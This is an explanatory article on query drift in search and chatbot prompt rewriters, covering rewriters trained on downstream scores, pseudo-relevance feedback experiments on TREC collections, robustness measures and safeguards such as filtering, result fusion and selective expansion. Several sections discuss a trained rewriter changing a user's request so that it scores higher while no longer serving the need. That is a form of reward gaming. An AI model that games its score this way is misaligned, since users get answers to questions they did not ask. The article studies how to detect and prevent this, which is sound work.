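# Query drift in prompt rewriters trained on downstream scores

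## What query rewriting is and what counts as drift

Query rewriting means changing a user's query or prompt before a search engine, chatbot or image generator processes it. A rewriter, which can be a simple rule or a language model, turns the text the user typed (the original request) into a rewrite, and the downstream system responds to the rewrite. Many developers now train rewriters on a downstream score, a number computed from what the system returns, such as the position of useful documents in a ranking or another model's rating of a chatbot's reply. This training may make requests clearer, but it may also change their meaning if that raises the score. Search researchers have studied a similar failure, called query drift, since the 1990s.

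### Why systems rewrite requests

Suppose a bird owner types "are electric heaters safe for parrots" into a search engine. The page with the answer may use the words "space heaters" and "cockatiels" instead. In *Modeling and Solving Term Mismatch for Full-Text Retrieval*, Zhao uses the term vocabulary mismatch for cases where the words of a query don't appear in documents relevant to it. The problem is common because people use different names for the same things. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) found that the chance of two people spontaneously choosing the same word for an object was below 0.20 in all five application areas they studied.

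Query expansion, the traditional remedy, adds terms to the original query. In pseudo-relevance feedback, a widely used form, the system runs the query once, assumes the top-ranked documents are relevant, and takes terms from them. RM3, a standard method that *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026) builds on, combines these terms with the original query and searches again. Language models can supply new terms without the first search. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten such methods, each of which turns an original query $q$ into a new query $q'$. One, GenQR, prompts a model for keywords and appends them to the query. Another, Query2Doc, appends a short passage that the model writes to look like an answer.

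With chatbots the trouble is more often vagueness. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, took real conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction and went back to the prompt that led to the disappointing reply. One such prompt read, in full, "Ruleta Casino". A rewriter received the prompt $u$ and the conversation so far, $H$, and produced a rewrite $u'$. A chatbot then answered the rewrite:

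$$u' = \text{Rewriter}(u, H), \qquad m' = \text{Chatbot}(u', H)$$

The aim was for the new reply $m'$ to be at least as good as the old reply $m$, or $Q(m') \ge Q(m)$ for some quality measure $Q$. The instructions required the rewriter to keep the user's intent, but the inequality compares only the replies. It doesn't test whether $u'$ has the same intent as $u$ unless $Q$ takes $u$ into account.

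A score of this kind also depends on which model writes the replies. When Sarkar and colleagues used the small model Llama-3-8B both to rewrite prompts and to write the replies, the new replies beat the originals in 36.5% of comparisons. When they kept it as the rewriter but had the much stronger GPT-4o write the replies, the figure rose to 58.9%.

Some related work does not change individual requests but tunes one fixed instruction, often called a system prompt, that accompanies every request to a model. *SePO* (2026), for example, optimizes the system prompt and leaves the model's weights, tools and workflow alone. A fixed instruction can make answers worse, but the model still receives the user's words as written, so query drift in the ordinary sense cannot occur. In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a static template for a whole task from prompts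 tailored to each query. Their tailored prompts are an intermediate case, because the tailoring may change only the instructions around a query, and drift becomes possible once a system can alter or replace the query itself.

### Training and scoring a rewriter

*WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter for short-video search in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The rewriter was trained by three common methods in succession and has access to a user's recent searches and viewing as well as the current query.

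They started with supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model pairs of inputs and target outputs and raises the probability of the targets. The targets included queries that users had typed after a first attempt led to no click, and a marker meaning that the query should stay unchanged.

Ren and colleagues next used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. They sampled 64 candidate rewrites per query. A candidate could serve as the better one in a pair if its top ten results included a relevant video that the user later watched, and as the worse one if its top hundred included no such video.

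The last stage was reinforcement learning. The rewriter samples several rewrites of the same request, a program scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The variant used here, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average of its group, in this case 32 samples. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the rewriter for moving its output distribution away from a reference model. Unusually, the score did not depend on search results. A rewrite earned 2 points if it exactly matched the user's own next query. Leaving the query alone earned 0.5 when that was the right decision, and every other output earned nothing. Ren and colleagues chose this strict rule because rewards based on later viewing can favour engaging videos over what the user was looking for. The training method and the score are separate choices, and the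 concern about drift is mainly about the score.

Search systems are usually scored on the relevant documents they retrieve. Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2013) defines recall as the fraction of all relevant documents that the system retrieved, and precision as the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant. Average precision rewards a system for placing relevant documents early. It is the mean, over all relevant documents, of the precision of the ranking down to each one, with zero for any document the system missed. If the only two relevant documents are at ranks 1 and 4, average precision is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over many information needs.

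Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, allows for degrees of relevance. For a single query, the formula in Stanford's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* is

$$\text{nDCG@}k = Z_k \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{2^{R_m}-1}{\log_2(1+m)}$$

where $R_m$ is the grade of the document at position $m$ and $Z_k$ scales a perfect ranking to 1. Before scaling, a document of grade 2 adds 3 points in first place and 1.5 in third. Researchers often report nDCG@10, which covers the first ten results.

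These formulas take the relevance grades as given, so the scores depend on what the assessors graded against. According to Stanford's online textbook, assessors should grade against the information need, which is what the user wants to know, because the query expresses it only imperfectly. In the textbook's example, someone wants to learn whether red wine lowers the risk of heart attacks more than white wine does. A page that contains every word of the query but doesn't address that question is not relevant. Grading this way ties the score to the user's need however the rewriter changes the text. An anchor is any part of a score or system that ties the result back to the original request in this way. V, Rathee and Anand (2026), in *When More Reformulations Hurt*, built an anchor into a search system that retrieves documents with many rewrites but uses a model that always judges them against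 the original query.

Chat replies rarely come with a list of correct documents, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates one or more replies against written criteria. Whether the judge acts as an anchor depends on its input. In the experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, GPT-4o compared two endings of a conversation, the original prompt with its reply and the rewritten prompt with the new reply, so it had access to the original prompt. A judge that receives only the rewrite and the new reply cannot detect that the subject has changed.

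### Query drift and its look-alikes

The classic definition of query drift, from Mandar Mitra, Amit Singhal and Chris Buckley's *Improving Automatic Query Expansion* (1998), is a change in the focus of a search topic that results from improper expansion. The meaning has hardly changed since. *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* uses "topic drift" for an expanded query that no longer represents the user's original intent. Modern rewriters can also delete and replace words, so the definition has to cover constraints. A rewrite drifts when it changes the topic or the constraints of a request so that it no longer serves the user's information need. Fidelity is the extent to which a rewrite keeps the topic and the stated constraints.

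Call the parrot owner's request A, and consider two rewrites of it:

- B: "are fumes from electric heaters dangerous to pet parrots"
- C: "how to use an electric heater safely at home"

B keeps the heater, the bird and the worry about harm, but C drops the bird. C may well score higher anyway, because general advice on heater safety is plentiful and a chatbot can assemble it into a clear, complete reply. An honest answer about parrots might be short and full of qualifications. A judge that reads C alongside its reply will find little to fault, even though the reply doesn't answer the owner's question about the parrot.

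The amount of wording that changes is a poor measure of drift. "Can a space heater hurt my cockatoo" shares almost no words with A but is close to it in meaning. Word overlap also fails to separate B from C. A has four content words: electric, heaters, safe and parrots. B and C each keep three of them, if "safely" in C counts as a form of "safe", and differ in which one they drop.

Useful specification is harder to tell from drift, because a rewriter that makes a vague request more precise has to add something the user did not write. B narrows "safe" to fumes, which is a reasonable guess but loses part of the request if the owner was thinking of burns or chewed cables. Sarkar and colleagues note that some prompts are so underspecified that no rewriter could work out the underlying need without making assumptions. A rewriter needs evidence of what the user wants now to justify an addition.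 Ren and colleagues give the example of a user who recently searched for videos of people eating cake, has recipe tutorials in their older history, and now searches for "crepe cake".

| Rewrite of "crepe cake" | Support in the user's history | Verdict of Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Crepe cake eating videos" | Recent searches | Useful specification |
| "How to make crepe cake" | Older recipe viewing | Intent drift |
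| "Dairy-free crepe cake recipe" | None for "dairy-free" | Hallucination |

The recipe rewrite rests on real evidence about the user and still changes the task, so support in the history is not enough to rule out drift. The dairy-free rewrite also changes the task, and it adds a constraint that nothing in the context supports. Ren and colleagues classify it as hallucination because they reserve "intent drift" for rewrites that the context supports. Both rewrites count as query drift under the broader definition, so Ren and colleagues' drift rates leave out some cases of it.

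Some rewrites are broken because the model stops halfway, prints its reasoning along with the query, or runs far past any useful length. These outputs can lower a fidelity measure even when the subject hasn't changed, and they need a different fix, such as a stricter format or a length limit. Length alone doesn't indicate drift. Query2Doc makes a query many times longer by design, and the added passage may stay on topic.

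The phrase "intent drift" also has an unrelated use. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), a study of chat interfaces to databases, applies it to users who withdraw or replace an earlier request. There the user's own intent changes, and a faithful system should follow that change.

### What would show that training causes drift

Finding rewrites like C in the output of a trained rewriter does not show that training produced them. Language models make assumptions about vague requests before anyone trains them on a score. The telling comparison is between a rewriter $R_0$ before training and the same rewriter $R_t$ after $t$ steps, on the same unseen requests and with the same downstream system. If $S$ is the average downstream score and $F$ the average fidelity, the pattern to look for is

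$$S(R_t) > S(R_0) \quad \text{and} \quad F(R_t) < F(R_0).$$

Evidence of drift requires the downstream score to rise while fidelity to the original query falls. If both fall, the training has probably just damaged the model. The evidence is stronger if the gap between score and fidelity widens as optimization pressure grows, for instance over more training steps.

Comparing finished systems doesn't show how much drift comes from training. Ren and colleagues report intent drift on 16.45% of the queries that needed rewriting for their reproduction of WeWrite, an earlier WeChat rewriter with 2 billion parameters, and on 4.16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training for the task. The difference in how often the models rewrite explains little of this gap. WeWrite changed 95.79% of those queries and Gemini 76.50%, but the drift rates per rewrite are still about 17% and 5%.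 The two models also differ greatly in size, and Gemini reasons at length before it answers while WeWrite does not. Without a drift rate for WeWrite's starting model, we can't tell how much of the gap came from training. The same is true of WeFair's own 2-billion-parameter rewriter, which has a drift rate of 5.36%. Its developers tested it after different combinations of training stages but published drift rates only for the finished model.

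Fidelity also needs a measure that is separate from the training score and uses the original request. An LLM judge can provide one if people have checked it. The judge in Ren and colleagues' study, which was also given the user's later behaviour, agreed with human reviewers on 96.6% of 500 outputs. But all 500 came from Gemini, and at Gemini's drift rate a random sample of that size would contain only about a dozen drifted rewrites. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge performs on a rewriter that drifts often.

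A rewriter can reach perfect fidelity by never changing anything, so any fidelity figure should be reported with the share of requests left unchanged. Ren and colleagues saw this risk in their own reward because the marker for leaving a request alone is easier to produce than an exact rewrite. They adjusted the data mix and the points to discourage overuse of the marker.

Even a clean before-and-after comparison can't show whether the score caused the drift or whether any further training would have had the same effect. To find out, researchers can train a second copy of the rewriter on the same requests for the same number of steps, using a score that includes an anchor. If only the copy trained without the anchor loses fidelity, the score is the cause.

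## Search experiments on how expansion changes a query's topic

In decades of experiments, pseudo-relevance feedback has fairly consistently raised average scores while making results worse for a substantial minority of queries.

### How feedback moves a query

The system treats the top-ranked documents as relevant, adds terms from them to the query, and sets new weights for all the terms before it searches again, as Harman and Buckley explain in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (2009).

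Rocchio's formula, from 1971, treats the query and each document as a vector, a list with one weight per term. Lavrenko and Allan, in *Real-time Query Expansion in Relevance Models*, give this version for feedback without a user:

$$Q' = \alpha Q + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i - \frac{\gamma}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i$$

Here $Q$ is the original query, the $R_i$ are the $N$ top-ranked documents, and the $L_i$ are $M$ low-ranked documents, which the system treats as irrelevant. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the original query counts, $\beta$ sets how strongly the top-ranked documents pull the query towards them, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the low-ranked ones push it away. A common choice is $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$.

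The parrot owner's question can be cut down to "heater", "safe" and "parrot", with a weight of 1 each. Suppose the first search returns a bird-care page containing "heater", "safe", "parrot" and "fumes", and four general guides that each contain "heater", "safe", "fire" and "cord". Each word has weight 1 in any document that contains it, and a document's score is the sum of the query weights of its words. The bird-care page comes first with 3 points, and each guide gets 2. Rocchio's formula then changes the query as follows.

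| Term | Original weight | Average in the five documents | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| heater | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| safe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| parrot | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| fire | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| cord | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| fumes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second search, the bird-care page scores 5.4 and each guide scores 5.6, so the only page that answers the question drops from first place to fifth. The word "parrot" is still in the query, with a higher weight than before, but it now counts for much less than "heater". A fidelity check that only looked for missing words would pass this rewrite.

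Relevance models do something similar with probabilities. They estimate how likely each word $w$ is to come from the same source as the query words $q_1, \dots, q_k$:

$$P(w \mid R) \approx \sum_{M} P(w \mid M)\, P(M \mid q_1 \dots q_k)$$

$P(w \mid M)$ is roughly the share of document $M$'s words that are $w$, adjusted so that words absent from the document don't get zero probability. $P(M \mid q_1 \dots q_k)$ is the document's weight, which is higher if the query words are probable under $M$. Lavrenko and Allan note that the main practical difference from Rocchio is that documents further down the ranking have less and less influence.

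RM3 mixes this feedback model with the original query. In the notation of the formula above, the mixture that Dehghani, Azarbonyad and colleagues (2016), in *Luhn Revisited*, describe is

$$P(w \mid q') = (1-\lambda)\,P(w \mid q) + \lambda\,P(w \mid R)$$

where $P(w \mid q)$ is the share of $w$ in the original query and $\lambda$ is the share given to feedback. The first term is a simple anchor, since it keeps part of the new query fixed to the user's words. In the example, "parrot" makes up a third of the original query. Suppose the bird-care page gets half of the total document weight because it alone matches all three words, and the four guides share the rest. "Parrot" then makes up an eighth of the feedback model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its share of the new query is about 23%, against 29% for "heater". The drift is milder than under Rocchio's formula with equal document weights, but it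 goes in the same direction.

### What the test collections measure

Most of the evidence comes from the test collections of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference. A TREC "topic" is a written statement of an information need. In *Overview of TREC 2004*, Voorhees gives the example "lead poisoning children". The description is a question about how young children are protected against lead from paint and water pipes. Further notes rule out documents about workers' problems with lead or about other poisons that threaten children. The person who wrote the topic also judges the documents. If expansion shifts the query towards lead in the workplace, the search retrieves documents judged irrelevant, and the score falls.

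These scores are therefore based on the information need. Running the same query with and without expansion, on the same system and against the same judgments, gives good evidence of whether expansion harmed that query. A lower score doesn't prove drift, because badly chosen weights can also spoil a ranking that stays on topic. Assessors also read only documents that some participating system ranked highly, and TREC treats the rest as irrelevant, so an expanded query could lose credit for relevant documents that no assessor read. This effect seems small. For the 1999 collection, Voorhees reports that removing the relevant documents that only one group had found changed that group's scores by less than 1%, for all automatic runs with a mean average precision of at least 0.1.

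These experiments can't show how training to maximize a downstream score affects a rewriter, because nobody trained Rocchio's formula or RM3 that way. Both add terms from the top documents, whatever those documents contain. Researchers did tune a few settings, such as the number of documents and terms, and Harman and Buckley write that most groups were content to get the best average. Such tuning is far weaker optimization pressure than updating a language model's weights. The telltale pattern for a trained rewriter is a higher score with lower fidelity. That pattern is unlikely on any single query in these experiments, because the score is anchored and drift usually lowers it.

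### How averages hide losses

In the summer of 2003, seven research groups attended a six-week workshop on why search results vary so much between topics. They ran eight systems on 150 TREC topics, with and without feedback. With each system's usual settings, feedback raised mean average precision on all eight, by 11% to 22%. The system that scored highest with feedback rose from 0.196 without it to 0.235.

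Lavrenko and Allan found gains of similar size with relevance models on four news collections, with 100 to 200 queries each. Effectiveness rose by 27% on Associated Press articles, 19% on the Wall Street Journal, 11% on the Los Angeles Times and 8% on the Financial Times. But when they took terms from only the top ten documents, results on three of the four collections were worse than with no expansion. On the Financial Times, the score fell from 0.233 to 0.208. Their method ranked documents by the feedback model alone, without RM3's fixed share for the original query. That may have made it more prone to such losses, although using more documents was enough to turn them into gains.

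A higher mean is compatible with many damaged queries. The following ten queries are invented, with average precision before and after expansion.

| Query | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.28 | +0.03 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
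| 9 | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| **Mean** | **0.30** | **0.33** | **+0.03** |

The mean rises by 10%, so a developer who chose systems by their mean would pick the expanded one, but four of the ten users get worse results. Query 10 loses nine tenths of its score, which lowers the mean by only 0.009 because the score was already low. Voorhees explained in a 2004 paper, quoted on the search blog The Noisy Channel (2012), that averages emphasize the topics a system already handles well, since poor topics have small scores by definition.

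The robustness index counts queries instead of adding up points. If expansion helps $N_+$ queries and hurts $N_-$ out of a set $Q$, then

$$RI = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{|Q|}$$

For the ten queries this is $(6-4)/10 = 0.2$. An index of 1 means that every query improved, and 0 means that gains and losses were equally common. Dehghani and colleagues reported the index for RM3 on three TREC collections after tuning RM3's settings by cross-validation, which keeps the tuning queries separate from the test queries. The last column is calculated from the index as $(1-RI)/2$, which is the share of queries that get worse if none stay the same. Any ties would make that share smaller.

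| Collection | Topics | Mean average precision without feedback | With RM3 | Robustness index | Largest possible share hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (news) | 250 | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.40 | 30% |
| WT10G (web pages) | 100 | 0.206 | 0.241 | 0.26 | 37% |
| GOV2 (US government sites) | 150 | 0.304 | 0.342 | 0.45 | 28% |

The true shares are probably close to these limits, because exact ties are rare when the measure covers the top 1,000 documents. So a well-tuned standard method with a built-in anchor raised the mean by 13% to 17% but made results worse for roughly three queries in ten.

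The index ignores how large the changes are. On GOV2, Dehghani and colleagues also tested a method called divergence minimization. Its index was 0.29, so it helped many more queries than it hurt, but the mean fell slightly, from 0.304 to 0.303. The average loss must therefore have been larger than the average gain.

A risk-sensitive measure takes size into account and charges extra for losses. If $\Delta_q$ is the change in score for query $q$, a simple version is

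$$U_a = \frac{1}{|Q|}\left(\sum_{\Delta_q > 0} \Delta_q \;-\; (1+a)\sum_{\Delta_q < 0} |\Delta_q|\right)$$

With $a = 0$, this is the change in the mean. With $a = 1$, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. The ten queries gain 0.65 in total and lose 0.35, so $U_1 = (0.65 - 0.70)/10 = -0.005$, and expansion looks slightly harmful. Expansion starts to look harmful once losses count about 1.9 times as much as gains. The right factor depends on how much worse it is for a user to lose good results than to gain them, so a formula can't determine it.

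The choice of baseline also matters. *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) describes a risk-sensitive task that compared systems against several baselines, including one that participants could supply. For a query rewriter, the natural baseline is the original request. If developers compare a new rewriter only with the previous one, they will see no change on queries that both damage.

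### The worst topics

TREC ran a Robust track from 2003 to improve results on poorly performing topics. Voorhees writes that its first year gave strong evidence that when researchers optimize average effectiveness, topics that already did well improve further, sometimes at the expense of the poor ones. This is the result in the older literature closest to the concern about trained rewriters. But here people chose the methods and settings by a score, and the result doesn't show that expansion in particular was responsible.

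In NIST's *Proceedings* (2003), Amati, Carpineto and Romano describe a system that expanded only some queries. On the worst topics it performed about as well as a system that never expanded queries, and over all topics it beat one that always did. This suggests that expansion helped little on the worst topics, and that skipping it for selected queries improved results overall.

In its second year, the track introduced a variant of mean average precision that uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A single near-zero score lowers it sharply. In the invented example, the geometric mean falls from 0.27 to 0.21, mostly because of query 10, while the ordinary mean rises.

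Tomlinson (2006) ran 22 experiments with blind feedback, another name for pseudo-relevance feedback, on collections in several languages. The ordinary mean and the geometric mean both rose in all 22. Tomlinson took it as known that feedback harms robustness, and concluded that neither mean is a suitable measure of robustness. The results could also mean, more simply, that feedback did little damage in those experiments. However, measures based only on the first relevant result detected some differences in robustness that the means missed, which supports Tomlinson's view. The first relevant result matters to someone who needs a single good page, and it can move down the list while the rest of the ranking improves.

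### Where the drift comes from

Albishre (2026), in *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, tested how often the top passages are relevant, using 97 queries from two recent TREC collections and BM25, a standard ranker that matches words. On average, 42.6% of the top ten passages were not relevant, and for about a quarter of the queries, the first passage was not relevant. Any grade above zero on a scale from 0 to 3 counted as relevant, which is a lenient standard.

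Albishre's headline figure, that 79% of the relevant passages in the top hundred were outside the top ten, is less informative because each query had about 27 relevant passages for ten places. Even a perfect ordering would have left about 67% outside. Choosing the best ten passages from the hundred would have raised the relevant share of the top ten from 57% to 90%, which is a fairer comparison. Albishre didn't expand any queries, so the study shows how often feedback begins with bad material but doesn't measure how often the query then drifts.

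Participants in the 2003 workshop repeated their feedback runs but deleted every irrelevant document before choosing 20 expansion terms. Scores rose steadily as the systems looked further down the ranking for relevant documents. One system rose from 0.226 with ordinary feedback from 20 documents to 0.370, and another rose from 0.217 to 0.292. Some of this gain may be circular, because a query built from known relevant documents tends to rank those documents highly. Still, the gain is much larger than the gain from ordinary feedback, and it supports the approach of Mitra, Singhal and Buckley's 1998 paper, which tried to prevent drift by refining the set of feedback documents.

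Relevant documents can cause drift too, because they often cover more than one subject. Dehghani and colleagues show this with the query "Nobel prize winners" and seven relevant news articles. A widely used feedback model gave "palestinian" almost the same weight as "physics", and gave "arafat" a weight not much lower. Those words were frequent in some of the articles, presumably ones about Yasser Arafat's peace prize, but had little to do with Nobel winners in general.

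Expansion can also lower a query's retrieval score even when the feedback documents are relevant. When Dehghani and colleagues gave RM3 only the relevant documents from the top ten, its robustness index on the WT10G web collection was 0.36, so up to 32% of the queries still got worse. The workshop participants also found some relevant documents that hurt every system when used for feedback.

Another cause is that the first search may already neglect part of the request. *Why current IR engines fail* (Buckley, 2009) reports on the workshop's failure analysis, in which participants spent 11 to 40 person-hours on each of 45 topics, reading what six systems had retrieved. Buckley classified 28 of the 45 as topics where systems had emphasised one part and neglected another. For a topic about stolen or forged art, they gave too little weight to "art". For one about disasters in transport tunnels,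 some emphasised the disasters and others the tunnels. Another topic was about what other countries were doing to save their own species and mentioned American efforts to save the spotted owl only as background, but all the systems concentrated on the owl and the American efforts.

Expansion does not explain all of this. Two of the six systems didn't use it, yet in 39 of the 45 topics essentially all the systems failed for the same reason. The imbalance must often have been there after the first search. Feedback can then reinforce it, as in the heater example, because documents that don't mention the parrot contribute no terms about parrots.

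The 28 cases also don't represent ordinary queries, because the organizers mostly picked topics with below-average scores and large differences between systems. Buckley alone sorted the failures into categories after the analysis. The participants' explanations were fallible, too. They often suspected that a system had given some term too little weight, and could check this against a near-optimal query built from the known relevant documents. Buckley was surprised how often that query contradicted their suspicions.

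Harman and Buckley looked for signs of drift that could be detected without relevance judgments. One was whether the top documents from the first search stayed near the top after expansion. The topics with the most stable rankings overlapped with those that feedback improved most, though the correlation between the two groups was a modest 0.287. Harman and Buckley suggest that when the top documents change a lot, the new search may have gone off topic by overemphasizing one aspect of the first results. But a large change can also mean that expansion found good documents the first search had missed.

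Topics containing an unusually rare term overlapped with the topics on which feedback did worst, with a correlation of 0.294. This is probably because the rare term was already finding the right documents, and adding more common terms diluted its effect. If so, feedback poses the greatest risk to the specific constraints that a user would most want to keep.

The right amount of expansion also varied widely between topics. For some of the systems, the best number of added terms tended to be close to either zero or a hundred. Choosing the best number for each topic in hindsight improved results by as much as 30%. Choosing it in advance is much harder. In the 2004 Robust track, every system had to rank the 250 topics by predicted difficulty, and Voorhees reports that none did this particularly well.

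## Search experiments on safeguards against drift

Search researchers looked for ways to keep the average gain from query expansion while harming fewer queries. They filtered the feedback, merged results from the expanded and original queries, skipped expansion for queries that seemed at risk, and limited how far the expanded query could move from the original. The best safeguards reduced losses without lowering the average score. But expansion may still have harmed a quarter to a third of queries, and nobody found a reliable way to predict which queries it would harm.

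### Better feedback

Mitra, Singhal and Buckley, whose 1998 paper defined query drift, checked the top documents before taking terms from them. In one version, people wrote a Boolean filter for each query, such as "heater AND (parrot OR bird)", and could also require the words to appear close together. In an automatic version, a program reranked the documents by how well they covered the different parts of the query. A query word added less to a document's score if it usually occurred alongside another query word that the document already contained. Filtering often prevented drift, and the automatic version was competitive with the best manual one.

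In the parrot owner's search for "heater", "safe" and "parrot", the example filter would keep the bird-care page and reject the four general guides. Rocchio's formula would then give each of the three query words a weight of 2 and "fumes" a weight of 1, so the bird-care page would score 7 points and each guide 4. But a strict filter may leave so few documents that a single odd one can skew the whole expansion.

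A simpler decision is how many documents to use. In *Robust Query-specific Pseudo Feedback Document Selection for Query Expansion*, Huang, Song and Rüger (2008) expanded each query ten ways, using the top 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 documents. They tested these versions on 393 queries over three news collections. Picking the best version of each query in hindsight gave a mean average precision 9% to 16% higher than using the best single number of documents for every query.

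Huang and colleagues tried to capture some of this gain automatically in three ways. The first method chose the version with the highest clarity score, which measures how much a version's word frequencies differ from those of the whole collection. The second chose the version that agreed best with a consensus ranking from all ten. The third combined the ten versions into one query.

| Method | Queries better than with the best fixed number | Queries worse |
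|---|---|---|
| Clarity score | 180 | 198 |
| Consensus ranking | 197 | 186 |
| Blend | 196 | 191 |

These results are close to chance. The blend had the best averages, from 0.1% below the best fixed number to 1.9% above it. This comparison is demanding, because a developer wouldn't know the best fixed number for a new collection. The results also provide little evidence about drift, because Huang and colleagues compared expanded queries only with each other, not with the original query.

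Dehghani and colleagues filtered words instead of documents. Their significant words model assumes that each word $t$ in a feedback document $d$ comes from one of three sources:

$$p(t \mid d) = \lambda_{d,sw}\,p(t \mid \theta_{sw}) + \lambda_{d,g}\,p(t \mid \theta_g) + \lambda_{d,s}\,p(t \mid \theta_s)$$

The general source $\theta_g$ covers words that are common everywhere, and the specific source $\theta_s$ covers words that are frequent in one feedback document but not in the others. An iterative procedure works out what is left, the significant words $\theta_{sw}$, and how much each source contributes to each document. Only the significant words go into the expanded query. Before normalization, the score of a word under the specific source is

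$$\sum_{i} p(t \mid d_i) \prod_{j \ne i} \bigl(1 - p(t \mid d_j)\bigr)$$

Dehghani and colleagues give the example of a word with probability 0.1 in each of three documents and another with probabilities 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5. The formula gives the first word 0.24 and the second 0.50, so the model is more likely to discard the second word, even though that word has the higher total probability. For the query "Nobel prize winners", the model removed "palestinian" and "arafat" from the leading terms and kept "science", "physics" and "peace".

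The method relies on most of the feedback documents being on topic. In the heater example, "fire" and "cord" appear in four of the five documents, while "parrot" and "fumes" appear only in the bird-care page. A rule that favours widely shared words would give less weight to "parrot". Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that removing specific words is a considerable risk, because such words are the most powerful search cues when they are relevant. Their regularized version anchors the model to the original query by treating it as an extra feedback document.

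This version's robustness index was between 0.05 and 0.08 higher than RM3's on all three test collections. Its average precision was also higher, but only slightly on the news collection (0.2945 against 0.2937). The anchor helped most when the feedback was unreliable. When Dehghani and colleagues used only documents known to be relevant, the version without the anchor had slightly better precision in the top 20 results on every collection.

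### Merging the old and new results

Zighelnic and Kurland (2008), in *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*, left the expanded query alone and merged its results with those of the original query. The idea is that a document which ranks well for both queries is less likely to be a product of drift. CombMNZ, a standard rule for merging, gives document $d$ the score

$$F(d) = n(d)\,\bigl[s_0(d) + s_1(d)\bigr]$$

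where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are its scores in the original and expanded searches, rescaled so that each list adds up to 1, and $n(d)$ is the number of lists that contain it. A document missing from a list scores 0 there.

Suppose the original search finds a bird-care page and a general guide to heater safety. The expanded search finds both, plus a useful page about space heaters and cockatiels. The scores below are invented.

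| Document | Original search | Expanded search | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-care page | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2 × 0.85 = 1.70 |
| General guide | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 × 0.80 = 1.60 |
| Cockatiel page | – | 0.35 | 1 × 0.35 = 0.35 |

Expansion alone puts the general guide first and the bird-care page last. Merging returns the bird-care page to first but pushes the cockatiel page from second to third. Expansion is meant to find pages like the cockatiel page, which answers the question in words the owner didn't use. In a list of a thousand documents, that page could fall much further.

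Fusion resembles RM3, which mixes the original query with feedback terms. If a document's score is a weighted sum over query terms, mixing two queries is equivalent to adding their scores. Fusion differs because it rescales the scores and uses $n(d)$, which favours documents that both searches found.

Zighelnic and Kurland found that fusing the results of the original and expanded queries performed significantly better than the original query alone and was more robust than expansion alone. Fusion adds little computation, because pseudo-relevance feedback already runs both searches. But it can't correct a mistake that both result lists share, and Buckley's failure analysis suggests that the search with the original query often neglects part of the request.

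### Expanding only some queries

Selective expansion uses the expanded query only when it seems safe. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2004), in *A Framework for Selective Query Expansion*, ran both searches and checked whether the words that mattered in the original results had become rare in the new ones. Their method needs no relevance judgments and has four steps:

1. Average the word frequencies of the top 100 documents from the original search to get a distribution $P_A$, and do the same for the expanded search to get $P_B$.
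2. Take the ten words most distinctive of the original results, which are those with the highest $P_A(w)\log_2[P_A(w)/P(w)]$, where $P(w)$ is the word's frequency in the whole collection. Call this set $T$.
3. Measure how much rarer these words have become:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{w \in T} P_A(w)\,\log_2 \frac{P_A(w)}{P_B(w)}}{\sum_{w \in T} P_A(w)}$$

4. If $D$ is above a threshold, show the original results.

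If every word in $T$ is a quarter as common in the new results, $D$ is 2. The threshold is the value that 95% of random one-word queries stay below. On the TREC 8 collection the threshold was 1.52, which means the distinctive words were about a third as common as before.

*A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion*, the longer report by Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, compares this method with expanding every query. The last three columns show how expansion would have affected the queries that the method did not expand. A query counts as helped or harmed if its average precision changes by more than 0.05.

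| Test set | Change in mean average precision from expanding selectively | Harmed | Little change | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 6 | +0.0184 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| TREC 8 | +0.0097 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Associated Press | +0.0019 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| TREC 5 | +0.0012 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TREC 1–3 | −0.0039 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TREC 7 | −0.0130 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Query Track | −0.0002 | 11 | 32 | 13 |

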